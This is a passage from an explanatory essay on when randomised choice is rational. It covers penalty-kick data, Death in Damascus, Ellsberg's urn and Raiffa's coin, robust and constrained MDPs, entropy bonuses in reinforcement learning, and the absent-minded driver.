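Palacios-Huerta tested both predictions on 1,417 penalties from professional matches between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Italy, Spain and England. Kickers scored from 80.1 per cent of them. He sorted the kicks by the kicker's stronger side, which for a right-footed player is the goalkeeper's right, and counted the few shots down the middle as shots to the stronger side. If "left" in the table above stands for the weaker side, the scoring rates he found were close to those in the example: 58 and 95 per cent for shots to the weaker side, and 93 and 70 per cent for shots to the stronger one. The minimax calculation for his figures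 gives these frequencies:

| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Kicks to the weaker side | 38.5% | 40.0% |
| Dives to that side | 42.0% | 42.3% |

Palacios-Huerta also looked at the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each been involved in at least 30 penalties. At the 5 per cent significance level, he could reject the hypothesis of equal success on the two sides for only three of these 42 players, and chance alone would produce about two rejections. He found no sign that players' choices depended on their own earlier choices, their opponents' earlier choices or past results. He described these findings as the first support for both predictions under natural conditions.

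The individual tests are weaker evidence than the averages because, with 30 to 50 kicks per player, they can miss large differences. One kicker scored with 93 per cent of his shots to one side and 69 per cent of those to the other, yet his test did not reject the theory at the 5 per cent level. The joint tests, which pool all 42 players, are stronger evidence, and they did not come close to rejecting it.

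Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002), in *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous*, used a smaller set of penalties in which most players appeared five times or fewer. That was too few to test players individually, so they worked out what the theory implies for a population of kickers with different strengths, and their data supported the main predictions. Palacios-Huerta later extended his own analysis to more than 9,000 kicks. A London School of Economics profile of his work also reports that the team that kicks first in a shoot-out wins 60 per cent of the time, an effect that the simple table of odds does not include. Coaches attribute this to the pressure on the team that kicks second.

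The evidence from tennis is more mixed. Mark Walker and John Wooders found that professionals won about equally often when serving to either side, but switched sides too often for a random sequence. People in laboratory experiments also usually switch too often, and researchers have mostly rejected the minimax predictions in those experiments.

Experience may explain part of the difference. *Experientia Docet* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2008) reports that professional footballers also came close to minimax play in a laboratory game with the same structure as a penalty kick. Other experimenters have since tested professionals who did not, so it remains doubtful how well the skill transfers outside the sport in which they learned it.

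Incentives also affect how well people randomise. People who are simply asked to write down a random sequence produce too few long runs of the same item. Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu (1992) instead had people compete against each other for money, and Icard reports that the resulting sequences passed fairly strict statistical tests. A few players used simple deterministic strategies and did at least as well as a random player, apparently because they had spotted patterns in their opponents' play. Others who tried such strategies did worse. Players in the same experiment therefore used both the safe policy and Kadane and Larkey's alternative, and the alternative worked only for those who had read their opponents correctly.

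These data cannot show that players randomise in their heads, because a kicker who follows his mood, as in Harsanyi's account, would produce the same frequencies as one with a perfect chance device. Palacios-Huerta describes the players as acting on instinct after years of practice. Many professionals keep written records of their opponents' penalties, so they would soon exploit a kicker's visible habit.

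The language models in Foster's tests had no opponent, but one could have exploited them. If a model that always picks the likelier letter when it reasons were told to shoot left with probability 4/11, it would shoot right every time, and score 70 per cent of the time against a keeper who had noticed. Gemma 4 tended to make its totals come out exactly right, so once it had picked a letter its allotted three times, an observer could be fairly sure that it would not pick that letter again.

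### Death in Damascus

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced an extreme case of prediction in 1978. A traveller must go to either Aleppo or Damascus. An oracle that she believes is never wrong has predicted which city she will choose and has sent Death to wait for her there. If she settles on Aleppo, she expects to die there, but if she changes her mind, she expects to die in Damascus.

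Suppose she can toss a fair coin to choose her city, and the oracle can foresee that she will toss it but not how it will land. Wherever Death waits, she has an even chance of going to the other city, so the coin raises her chance of survival from 0 to 1/2. A biased coin would help less. If it sent her to Aleppo with probability 0.7, an oracle who knew this would send Death to Aleppo, and she would survive with probability 0.3. A fair coin can also help against an imperfect oracle. If the oracle correctly predicts a deliberate choice with probability *r*, she survives with probability 1 − *r* by choosing and 1/2 by tossing, so the coin is better whenever *r* is above 1/2.

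That comparison treats her choice as evidence of where Death is. *Causal decision theory* counts only what an act would cause, and Death is already in one city or the other when she chooses. Suppose she thinks Death is in Damascus with probability 0.6. Going to Aleppo then gives her a 0.6 chance of survival and tossing a coin gives her 0.5, so she should go to Aleppo. But once she decides on Aleppo, she has reason to think that Death is there, and Damascus becomes the better choice. Her beliefs are stable only at 0.5, where the two cities and the coin are equally good. The coin is never strictly better than both cities on this calculation, by the same averaging argument as before.

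Even so, Icard, citing Harper and Arif Ahmed (2014), notes that both supporters and critics of causal decision theory have argued that randomising can be rational here. One attraction of the coin is that deciding to toss it, unlike deciding on a city, gives the traveller no reason to change her mind. An agent that learned by trial and error would face the same instability. If it usually went to Aleppo, it would nearly always meet Death there and would do well on its rare visits to Damascus. It would then start going to Damascus, where the same thing would happen.

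Whether the traveller can follow the coin without regret depends on what the oracle can see. If it can read her mind after the coin has landed, it knows where she is going, and she will wish for another coin. If it can see only what happens before the toss, she can look at the result and set off without regret. The oracle might also punish her for using a coin. Counting survival as 1 and death as 0, a penalty of 0.2 for tossing reduces the coin's value from 0.5 to 0.3, which is still better than certain death. A penalty above 0.5 would make tossing worse than certain death in either city. If the oracle could respond to a predicted toss by sending Death to both cities, the coin would be worth the same as a deliberate choice. In these versions tossing the coin has consequences of its own, as it did with the judgmental acquaintance and his cookies, so its value depends on how the oracle responds.

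Even the favourable version does not show that randomness is valuable in itself. Zollman's point about predictors applies here too, because the traveller benefits only from the oracle's uncertainty, not from her own. The poker bettor gets the same benefit without a coin. He knows exactly when he will bluff, and his opponent's ignorance of one card is enough to protect him. The traveller needs the coin because she has no information that the oracle lacks.

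## Decisions when the odds are unknown or the average is constrained

A kicker who uses the safe mixture prepares for the worst because a goalkeeper is trying to bring it about. Some decision theorists recommend similar caution to an agent that has no opponent but does not know the odds. For example, they think it can be worth tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on when a ball is drawn from an urn with unknown proportions of each colour.

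The urn comes from Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A bettor names a colour and an urn, and wins a prize if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer the first urn in either case. No single probability fits these choices, because they imply that red and black each have less than an even chance in the second urn, yet the two chances must add up to one. Ellsberg considered this behaviour deliberate and orderly, and thought that a simple rule could describe it.

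Uncertainty of this kind, where the agent has no single probability for an event but only a range or a set, is called *ambiguity*.

### Ranking options by their lowest expected utility

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, set out the best-known rule for choosing under ambiguity. The agent has a set *C* of probability distributions that it takes seriously, and values each action at

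*V*(*a*) = min over *p* in *C* of Σ *p*(*s*) × *U*(*a*, *s*).

It calculates each action's expected utility under every distribution in the set *C* and picks the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. If *C* contains only one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility maximisation.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent's preferences follow this rule exactly when they meet a short list of conditions, most of which are close to those of the standard theory. The most important condition here is *uncertainty aversion*: if the agent is indifferent between two actions, it must like an even blend of their payoffs at least as much as either. For example, if a bet on red pays 1 when the ball is red and 0 when it is black, and a bet on black pays the reverse, the even blend pays a half whatever the colour.

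The rule is less cautious than judging each option only by its worst outcome, however unlikely. Zollman points out that a traveller who judged flights that way would always book the one with the long connection, because any short connection might fail.

### Raiffa's coin

Suppose the bettor knows that the share of red balls in the second urn is between 0.3 and 0.7. A bet on red might have only a 0.3 chance of winning, and so might a bet on black, so the rule values each at 0.3. In 1961 Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that she could toss a fair coin and bet on red if it came up heads and on black if it came up tails. If *q* is the share of red balls, her chance of winning is then

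0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5,

whatever *q* is. More generally, if she bets on red with probability *k*, her chance of winning is 0.5 + 2(*k* − 0.5)(*q* − 0.5). Over the possible values of *q*, the lowest this can be is 0.5 − 0.4|*k* − 0.5|. A coin that favours red three to one therefore guarantees 0.4, and only a fair coin guarantees 0.5.

The averaging argument fails because the two bets have different worst cases. A bet on red does worst when *q* is 0.3 and a bet on black does worst when *q* is 0.7, and the urn can't have both shares at once. If the same *q* were worst for both bets, mixing them would gain nothing.

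Raiffa meant the coin as a criticism of Ellsberg's bettors. By tossing it to choose between the two bets on the second urn, a bettor gets an even chance of winning, the same as the first urn offers, so she has no reason to pay extra for the first. An expected utility maximiser doesn't need the coin, because for any single value of *q*, one of the two bets wins at least half the time.

*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) describes the general result behind this, which Kuzmics proved earlier. If an agent can randomise and stick to the outcome, and follows any of the usual models of ambiguity aversion, its choices will also be consistent with expected utility for some single probability. In the urn, that probability is one half. Someone who holds it is indifferent between red, black and the coin, whereas the ambiguity-averse bettor strictly prefers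 the coin.

### Before or after the toss

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, argues that Raiffa took for granted that the bettor would evaluate the coin toss separately for each colour of ball, which gives an even chance both times. She could instead evaluate it separately for each side of the coin. After heads she holds a bet on red, and after tails a bet on black. The rule values each bet at 0.3, so the average is also 0.3 and tossing the coin gains her nothing.

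Saito thinks both evaluations are legitimate, and that the second makes more sense to someone who thinks of the ball's colour as settled only after the toss. His model gives Raiffa's evaluation a weight δ between 0 and 1, which makes the coin worth

0.5δ + 0.3(1 − δ).

A bettor with δ = 1 believes the coin removes all the ambiguity, and one with δ = 0 believes it removes none.

Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, allow part of the uncertainty to be settled before the agent acts and the rest afterwards. Suppose earlier events have determined whether *q* is in the lower range, from 0.3 to 0.5, or the upper range, from 0.5 to 0.7, but its exact value depends on what happens after the coin toss. In the upper range, a bet on red is worth at least 0.5 and a bet on black at least 0.3, so the coin is worth 0.4. In the lower range the two figures swap and the coin is again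 worth 0.4, so tossing it removes the ambiguity about the range but not the ambiguity within it.

The order of events seems a weak reason to doubt the coin if nothing can respond to the toss. If a bettor tosses a coin today to pick a team in next week's football final, the result of the match doesn't depend on the toss, and the bettor has a one-half probability of backing the winner. The lower value is right if the odds can change in response to the toss, as when a dishonest dealer fills the urn after hearing the bet, but then the bettor has a real opponent.

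### Do people want the coin?

Kuzmics and colleagues offered people Raiffa's coin in an experiment. One urn held 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and the other held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown ratio. Everyone could bet on white, green or yellow. Some could also choose a fourth option, in which a third party would toss a coin after the draw to decide whether the bet was on green or yellow. This option wins half the time, so it is better than white, which wins 49 per cent of the time.

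Some participants first watched one or two short videos. One explained that the coin gives an even chance whether the ball is green or yellow. The other said that, whichever way the coin lands, nobody can state the chance of winning. Each group had between 44 and 60 people.

| | Bet on white | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Coin on offer, no video | 37% | 26% |
| Coin on offer, first video | 29% | 67% |
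| Coin on offer, both videos | 23% | 55% |
| No coin on offer, no video | 45% | – |
| No coin on offer, both videos | 58% | – |

The videos contained no new facts about the bets, and many participants therefore cannot have fully understood the choice without them. Among those who saw both videos, 58 per cent of people without the offer of a coin bet on white, compared with 23 per cent of those offered one. Kuzmics and colleagues infer that up to 35 per cent of people would like a coin but cannot toss one in their heads and keep to the result. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the rise from 45 to 58 per cent in the groups without a coin could easily be chance, and the researchers chose to compare the 58 and 23 per cent only after seeing the data. The 23 per cent who bet on white even when offered a coin fit no standard model of ambiguity aversion.

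Experimenters may also accidentally let participants randomise. Many pay participants for only one randomly selected decision, so someone who bets on red in one question and black in another has Raiffa's mixture of the two bets. *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon 2022) estimates that about half of ambiguity-averse participants treat their decisions as a single problem, so such experiments can understate people's aversion to ambiguity.

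### Planning with unknown odds

The same reasoning carries over to a series of decisions. In a *robust MDP*, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities belong to some set 𝒫, and looks for the policy π with the best worst case:

max over π of min over *P* in 𝒫 of E[Σ γ^*t* × reward at time *t*].

Suppose the workshop owner now has to run her machine hard in every period and can use either of two oils. The chance of a breakdown is *b* with the first and 0.4 − *b* with the second, and she knows only that *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3. If she always uses the same oil, the breakdown rate might be as high as 0.3, and a working machine would then be worth about 36.2. If she tosses a fair coin in each period to choose the oil, the rate is 0.2 whatever *b* is, and a working machine is worth 54.2, as in the earlier example. Keeping records to find out which oil is better could earn her more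 in practice, but it can't raise the guaranteed value above 54.2, because *b* might be exactly 0.2, which would make the oils equally good.

The coin helps her only because the oils' odds are linked, so if one oil is bad, the other must be good. If each oil could separately have a breakdown rate as high as 0.3, the coin would guarantee no more than 36.2. Researchers call a set of probabilities *rectangular* if it lets parts of the problem vary separately. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) explains how the best kind of policy depends on which parts can vary separately.

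If the odds can vary separately for each action in each state, the set of possible odds is called *(s, a)-rectangular*, and some deterministic policy based only on the current state is optimal. Each action has its own worst case, and a mixture of actions is worth the average of those worst cases, so the earlier averaging argument still applies.

The set is *s-rectangular* when the odds of different actions are linked within a state but not across states, as with the two oils. The agent still needs to look only at the current state, but in some problems every optimal policy is randomised.

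If the odds are also linked across states, every optimal policy may be both randomised and dependent on the past. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved this in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They also showed that even finding the worst case for a given policy is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

These results are for discounted rewards. For the long-run average reward, Vieille (2023) reports that deterministic policies based on the current state are still enough in the (s, a)-rectangular case, but in the s-rectangular case a policy that uses the past can do strictly better than any policy that ignores it.

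A planner could avoid randomising by assuming that all the odds vary separately, but this is needlessly pessimistic when they don't. The owner would prepare for two bad oils even though she knows that at most one is bad. According to Ho and colleagues, s-rectangular sets typically lead to better policies, for instance when the planner estimates the set from data. Their algorithms also remove much of the practical objection to these sets, since they often take only a logarithmic factor longer than solving an ordinary MDP.

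### Rewarding randomness in a policy

Some reinforcement learning methods give the agent a bonus for the entropy of its policy, so it gives up some reward to keep its actions varied. The bonus is best known as an aid to learning. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine proved that it also protects the agent against certain disturbances.

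A single decision shows how. Action A should pay 1 and action B should pay 0, but a disturbance may lower A's reward by *c*₁ and B's by *c*₂, where a negative number means a rise. The only limit is that the average of *e*^*c*₁ and *e*^*c*₂ cannot exceed 1, so a large fall in one reward has to come with a rise in the other. If the agent picks A with probability *k*, its lowest possible expected reward works out as

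*k* + *H*(*k*) − ln 2,

where *H*(*k*) is the entropy of the policy in natural logarithms. Since ln 2 is a constant, the policy with the best guarantee is the one that maximises reward plus entropy. An agent that always picks A guarantees itself only 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, because the disturbance can fall entirely on A. One that picks A with probability 0.73 guarantees itself 0.62. The price is that it earns 0.73 instead of 1 when there is no disturbance.

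Eysenbach and Levine extended this to many decisions in a row and to disturbances in the transition probabilities. The result for transition probabilities is weaker, because the agent has to maximise a modified reward together with the entropy, and this maximises only a lower bound on its worst-case performance. The range of disturbances also follows from the mathematics, so an engineer worried about a particular fault cannot assume that the entropy bonus covers it. Eysenbach and Levine recommended the method for its simplicity and did not claim that it was the best available.

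In the same year, Esther Derman and colleagues showed that s-rectangular robust MDPs are equivalent to MDPs with two such adjustments to the objective, which makes the robust MDPs almost as quick to solve as ordinary ones. Ho and colleagues point out that the worst-case "probabilities" in this method may be negative or fail to add up to 1, which can make the policy too cautious, and that the method works only if the set of possible odds is small.

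### Rules that care about the spread

A coin can also appeal to an agent that knows the odds, if it doesn't rank options by expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a theory in which agents may give more or less weight to the chance of doing well. For a gamble with two outcomes, the *risk-weighted expected utility* is

worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome),

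where *p* is the probability of the better outcome and *r* is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility.

Zollman's example has two gambles and an agent with *r*(*p*) = √*p*, which exaggerates the chance of doing well. The first gamble pays −10 with probability 0.1 and 2 otherwise. The second pays 10 with probability 0.1 and −2 otherwise. Their values are

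−10 + √0.9 × 12 ≈ 1.38 and −2 + √0.1 × 12 ≈ 1.79.

If the agent takes the first gamble with probability *k*, all four outcomes become possible. The theory starts from the worst and adds each improvement, weighted by *r* of the chance of doing at least that well:

−10 + 8√(1 − 0.1*k*) + 4√(0.1 + 0.8*k*) + 8√(0.1 − 0.1*k*).

This is highest when *k* is about 0.517, where it is about 2.42, well above the value of either gamble.

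This agent enjoys risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*² instead, the agent is cautious. The gambles are then worth −0.28 and −1.88, and a fair coin between them is worth −1.76, so it should take the first gamble. Under the worst-expectation rule, however, the cautious agent prefers the coin. Zollman concludes that disliking risk is not firmly connected to disliking randomised choices.

Firms and investors often use other measures of risk. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, asked under which of these measures a random decision can be better than every deterministic one. In their main example, a manager has to pick one of several projects, each with an even chance of a low or a high return. She scores a project by its mean return minus its *semi-variance*, the average squared shortfall below that mean. Three of the projects have the following returns, in millions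 of dollars.

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low return | 0.45 | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| High return | 0.59 | 1.79 | 5.39 |
| Mean | 0.52 | 0.92 | 2.65 |
| Score | 0.52 | 0.53 | −1.13 |

Project 2 has the best score of any single project, but the manager does better, scoring 0.69, if she picks project 1 with probability 0.81 and project 4 with probability 0.19. Project 4 does badly by itself because its low return is 2.75 below its own mean. The mixture's mean is only 0.92, so the same low return is 1.02 below it. The gain comes from a peculiarity of the measure, which penalises a loss more heavily when the average is higher.

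Most of the common measures don't have this peculiarity. Delage and colleagues show that randomising never helps a manager who judges projects by expected utility, by mean and variance, or by the average loss in some worst percentage of cases. Nor does it help, with any measure that rewards diversification, if she can divide her money between projects in any proportion, because the divided investment is at least as good as the lottery. Randomising is a substitute for dividing a bet that can't be divided, so Raiffa's bettor wouldn't need a coin if she could put half her stake on each colour and cared only about her average winnings.

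Randomising is useful much more widely when the odds are ambiguous. Delage and colleagues prove that for any ambiguity-averse measure that satisfies a mild continuity condition, there is some decision in which randomising is strictly better. Their proof uses an urn with *K* colours in unknown proportions. The player names a colour, loses $1 if the ball drawn has that colour and wins $1 if it does not. Every ball might be the colour she names, so any choice could mean a certain loss. If she picks the colour at random, she loses with probability 1/*K*. With seven colours, her expected gain is about 71 cents.

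The effect can be large in less artificial cases. Delage and colleagues made the odds of the manager's projects uncertain, but limited how far they could be wrong in total. The best single project then guaranteed an average return of $0.50 million, while a lottery over three riskier projects guaranteed $1.48 million, because the odds of all three could not be at their worst at the same time.

### A limit on the average cost

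An agent that knows all the odds and ranks options by expected utility may still need to randomise if it has to keep some average within a limit. Suppose a factory can run a furnace each day, which earns 10 and produces one unit of smoke, or leave it idle, which earns nothing and produces no smoke. Its permit allows an average of half a unit of smoke a day. If the factory runs the furnace with probability *k*, it earns an average of 10*k* a day and produces an average of *k* units of smoke, so it does best within the limit at *k* = 0.5, where it earns 5. If it could neither randomise nor remember its past choices, it would have to either run the furnace every day, which the permit forbids, or always leave it idle.

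The averaging argument still holds in one sense, because no mixture earns more than running the furnace every day, but the smoke limit rules that option out. We can also replace the limit with a charge of 10 per unit of smoke. Running the furnace and leaving it idle are then both worth nothing, so the coin only breaks a tie, but its bias still matters because it determines how much smoke there is.

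An MDP with limits of this kind is a *constrained MDP*. In a finite one with discounted rewards and costs, the best policy based on the current state needs little randomness. With one limit, there is always an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions. Each further limit can add at most one more randomised choice.

A factory manager with a calendar can run the furnace every other day instead of flipping a coin. This also earns an average of 5 a day, and keeps to the limit more reliably. Over 100 days, alternating runs the furnace exactly 50 times, while flipping a coin has a 46 per cent chance of running it more than 50 times. The coin therefore satisfies a limit on expected smoke, but may exceed the same limit on actual smoke.

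### After the coin lands

Zollman's point about regret applies to all these uses of a coin. Suppose his traveller knows only that the chance of a delay is between 0.2 and 0.7, and judges each option by its lowest expected utility. The short connection is worth 1 to her if her first flight is on time and 0 if it is late. The long connection is worth 0.3 if the flight is on time and 0.8 if it is late, because she is then pleased with her caution. The lowest expected utility is 0.30 for the short connection, 0.40 for the long one, and 0.475 for a fair coin toss between them, so she asks a friend to toss a coin and book accordingly. When the friend tells her that it is the short connection, she has an option she values at 0.30 and wishes she had booked the long one.

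The gambler and the manager can end up in the same position:

| | Coin, before the toss | If it lands badly | Best choice without a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights (lowest expected utility) | 0.475 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Gambles (Buchak's rule) | 2.42 | 1.38 | 1.79 |
| Projects (mean minus semi-variance) | 0.69 | −1.13 | 0.53 |

The manager is tempted to back out even if the draw favours project 1, because its score of 0.52 is slightly below project 2's. Raiffa's bettor has a milder problem. Once the coin toss has settled on red, she values her bet at 0.3 and would like another toss, but she would be no happier with black. The workshop owner is in the same position after each coin toss, and an agent trained with an entropy bonus would prefer A whenever its policy selects B. The factory would also rather run its furnace on days when the toss leaves it idle. But if it did so every time, it would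 break the limit, so its regret is no reason to wish it had chosen a different policy.

The usual reply is that the agent can commit in advance. The traveller can have her friend book the flight without telling her which one. In the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, the experimenters placed the bet, so nobody could toss again. An engineer who installs a randomised policy in a controller makes a similar commitment, because the controller does not re-evaluate the policy after each draw.

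Commitment ensures that the agent acts on the coin's result, but it does not explain why she should want to be bound by it. The traveller learned nothing about the weather from the toss. She values her booking less than before only because she has applied the same rule to one flight instead of to the whole plan. Someone who favours the coin can answer that she had reason to evaluate the plan, and that judging one result alone ignores the protection the other gave her. But the traveller then has to stop applying her rule halfway through the plan. Saito cites a proof by Jürgen Eichberger, Simon Grant and David Kelsey that an agent whose preferences stay consistent over time has no preference for randomising. According to Zollman, several theorists who accept sets of probabilities have rejected the worst-expectation rule for broadly this reason and use other rules.

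## Agents that cannot remember or tell situations apart

An agent that remembers everything can make all its random choices in advance and follow the list of results, so randomising gains it nothing, even over a long series of decisions. A forgetful agent cannot follow such a list because it doesn't know which entry it has reached. It can still randomise afresh at each decision, and sometimes this produces behaviour that no random choice among its deterministic policies could match.

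### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. He lives off the second exit of the highway, and getting home is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

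He would like to pass the first exit and take the second, but he can't carry out a plan that treats the junctions differently. That leaves two deterministic policies. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If he tosses a fair coin in the bar to choose between these policies, he can expect 0.5. But suppose he tosses a coin at each junction and continues with probability *p*. His expected payoff is then

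4 × *p*(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

A fair coin earns him 1.25. The best coin has *p* = 2/3 and earns him 4/3. With it he gets home on two trips in nine, while neither deterministic policy ever gets him home.

An agent that forgets can benefit from randomising only if it can also face what looks to it like the same decision twice in one run of events. Piccione and Rubinstein prove this, crediting the proof to J. R. Isbell (1957), and call the condition *absentmindedness*. If an agent can face each decision only once, its expected payoff is linear in the probabilities it uses there, so it can replace those probabilities with the best single action, one decision at a time, and lose nothing. The driver uses the same *p* twice, so its expected payoff includes a *p*² term. A longer road would add higher powers of *p*, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes the general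 problem as maximising a polynomial.

The agent could be a forgetful person, though Isbell had in mind an organisation whose members share the same interests but act at different times, perhaps without being able to communicate. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that the model suits AI agents better than people in one respect, because it is clear what an artificial agent will and won't remember.

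Icard gives his driver at the stop sign a similar problem. She will meet 35 signs, each with a one in ten chance of a patrol, and a ticket still costs her 20. But wear on the car now compounds, so stopping *K* times costs 1.1^*K*. Her best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through the other three, at an average cost of 27.1. If she cannot remember what she did at earlier signs, then without randomising she must either stop every time, which costs 28.1, or never stop, which costs 71 on average. Driving through each sign with probability 0.1 costs 27.4 on average, which achieves most of the saving that memory would allow. If every stop caused the same wear, the expected cost would be linear in the probability of stopping, and randomising would not help.

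### Second thoughts at the junction

The absent-minded driver became famous because he can want to change his plan without learning anything new. Suppose he has no coin and decides in the bar to continue at every junction. When he reaches one, he reasons that he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting now seems to be worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2, while continuing will take him to the motel, worth 1. So he wants to exit, although he always knew that he would reach a junction. But if he always exits, he must be at the first junction, because he would never reach the second, and at the first junction he should continue.

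Having a coin does not obviously help. If he continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the second junction on two trips out of three, so at any junction the probability that it is the first is 3/5. Suppose he now reconsiders *p*, and will use the new value at the next junction too if there is one. His expected payoff is

0.6 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*p*),

which is 1.6 if he keeps *p* = 2/3 and 1.8 if he switches to *p* = 1/3. The only value he would never want to change is 4/9, and seen from the bar that is worth just 1.19.

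Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there was a paradox. They argued that a driver at one junction can decide only what to do there, and must take his behaviour at the other as given. If he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction, then exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (4/3 + 2/3) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6. He therefore has no reason to depart from the plan. On this account, the coin makes his position stable. Without it, he would want to exit if he expected to continue at the other junction, and to continue if he expected to exit there, like the traveller trying to avoid Death.

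Piccione and Rubinstein replied to this and other responses in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). They were not persuaded, and asked why a driver should believe that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. They considered several ways of modelling the driver reasonable and saw no grounds for calling one of them correct.

Part of the puzzle comes from counting some trips twice. Suppose the driver makes 900 trips with *p* = 2/3. He reaches the first junction 900 times and the second 600 times. He gets home 200 times and ends up at the motel 400 times, for a total payoff of 1,200, or 4/3 per trip. But if he asks at each of the 1,500 junction visits what his present trip will earn, the answers average 1.6, because trips that reach the second junction are counted twice. A commenter on Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* made this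 point and concluded that the average over junctions is the right basis for bets offered at every junction but the wrong quantity to maximise. Wei Dai asked why the driver shouldn't just remember the plan, or work it out again, and follow it.

In *The Absentminded Driver*, a draft paper, Schwarz (2008) blames the way the driver assigns probabilities. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should consider an event more likely because it would make the agent face the same situation twice, which is known as the Sleeping Beauty problem. Schwarz shows that if the driver does not give such an event extra weight, he assigns probability 2/3 instead of 3/5 to being at the first junction, and his calculation there gives 4*p* − 3*p*² again. But an agent that follows this rule can lose money. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a related case in which such an agent has an even chance of facing a decision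 once or twice. At each decision, it accepts a bet that wins $1.10 if it faces the decision once and loses $1 if it faces it twice. Since it accepts the losing bet twice, it loses 45 cents on average.

The dispute is about how the driver should reason at the junction and doesn't change the value of the coin. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves call commitment to the original plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". Another commenter on Wei Dai's post said the example proved Yudkowsky wrong to claim that any algorithm with a random element could be improved by making it deterministic. The commenter is right if the driver's memory has to stay as it is. If the driver could remember passing a single junction, he would earn 4 every time and would not need the coin.

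### A guesser with two states

An agent with little memory can also benefit from randomising when it only has to draw conclusions from evidence. Icard illustrates this with a result that Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover published in the early 1970s. Someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. The first coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. After each toss, a machine guesses which coin it is. The machine has only two states, one for each guess, so it can remember only its current guess.

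Tails is ten times as likely with the second coin. The best deterministic machine therefore guesses the first coin until it sees tails, then guesses the second for ever. After *n* tosses, it is right with probability

½ [0.99^*n* + (1 − 0.9^*n*)].

This reaches 85 per cent after 25 tosses, then falls to 68 per cent after 100, 57 per cent after 200 and barely over 50 per cent after 500. The machine does worse with more evidence because even the first coin eventually lands tails, and the machine then cannot return to its earlier state.

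When Hellman and Cover's randomised machine is guessing the second coin and sees heads, it switches back to guessing the first with a probability of about 0.033. If the coin is the first one, the machine leaves the right guess on 1 per cent of tosses and returns to it on about 3.3 per cent, so in the long run it spends 3.3/(3.3 + 1), or 77 per cent, of its time on the right guess. The share is the same if the coin is the second one. No lottery over two-state deterministic machines could match this, because a lottery only averages their scores, and those scores are all close to chance after 500 tosses.

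A deterministic machine with more states can improve its accuracy by counting consecutive heads. If it guesses the first coin only when the last *m* tosses were all heads, it is right with probability ½ [0.99^*m* + (1 − 0.9^*m*)]. This is the same formula as before, but *m* is now a fixed number instead of the length of the whole sequence. With *m* = 1, which takes two states, the machine is right 54.5 per cent of the time. It overtakes the randomised machine at *m* = 10, which takes 11 states, and does best at *m* = 25, where it is right 85 per cent of the time with 26 states. A deterministic machine of this kind therefore needs about nine extra states to make up for not randomising. Icard reports that randomising helps in the same way for any finite number of states.

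### Counting customers

Icard's other example of using a coin to save memory is a restaurant owner who wants to know how many different people visited in a year. She expects thousands, many of whom will come back several times, and she doesn't have enough memory to store a list. A result by Noga Alon, Yossi Matias and Mario Szegedy implies that no deterministic method with so little memory gives even an approximately correct count for every possible sequence of customers.

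A randomised method can estimate how many different customers visit in a year. Before the year begins, the owner picks a random *hash function*, a rule that turns each customer's name into a number between 0 and 1. She keeps only the smallest number she has seen, *Z*, and at the end of the year her estimate is 1/*Z*. Repeat visits have no effect, because the same name always gives the same number. The smallest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1 is 1/(*n* + 1) on average, so with 999 customers *Z* will typically be near 0.001. A single hash function gives only a rough estimate, out by a factor of more than two about half the time, but she could run several and combine the results.

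The owner's situation differs somewhat from the driver's because she randomises only once, at the start. Her method is therefore a lottery over deterministic methods, each with its own hash function. If she had definite probabilities for the possible sequences of customers, the averaging argument would apply and some fixed hash function would do at least as well on average. Choosing at random gives her a guarantee for every sequence, including those on which any particular function would do badly. Her reason to randomise is therefore closer to the kicker's than to the driver's, although the difficulty arises only because her memory is small.

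### Pigeons, and people who forget

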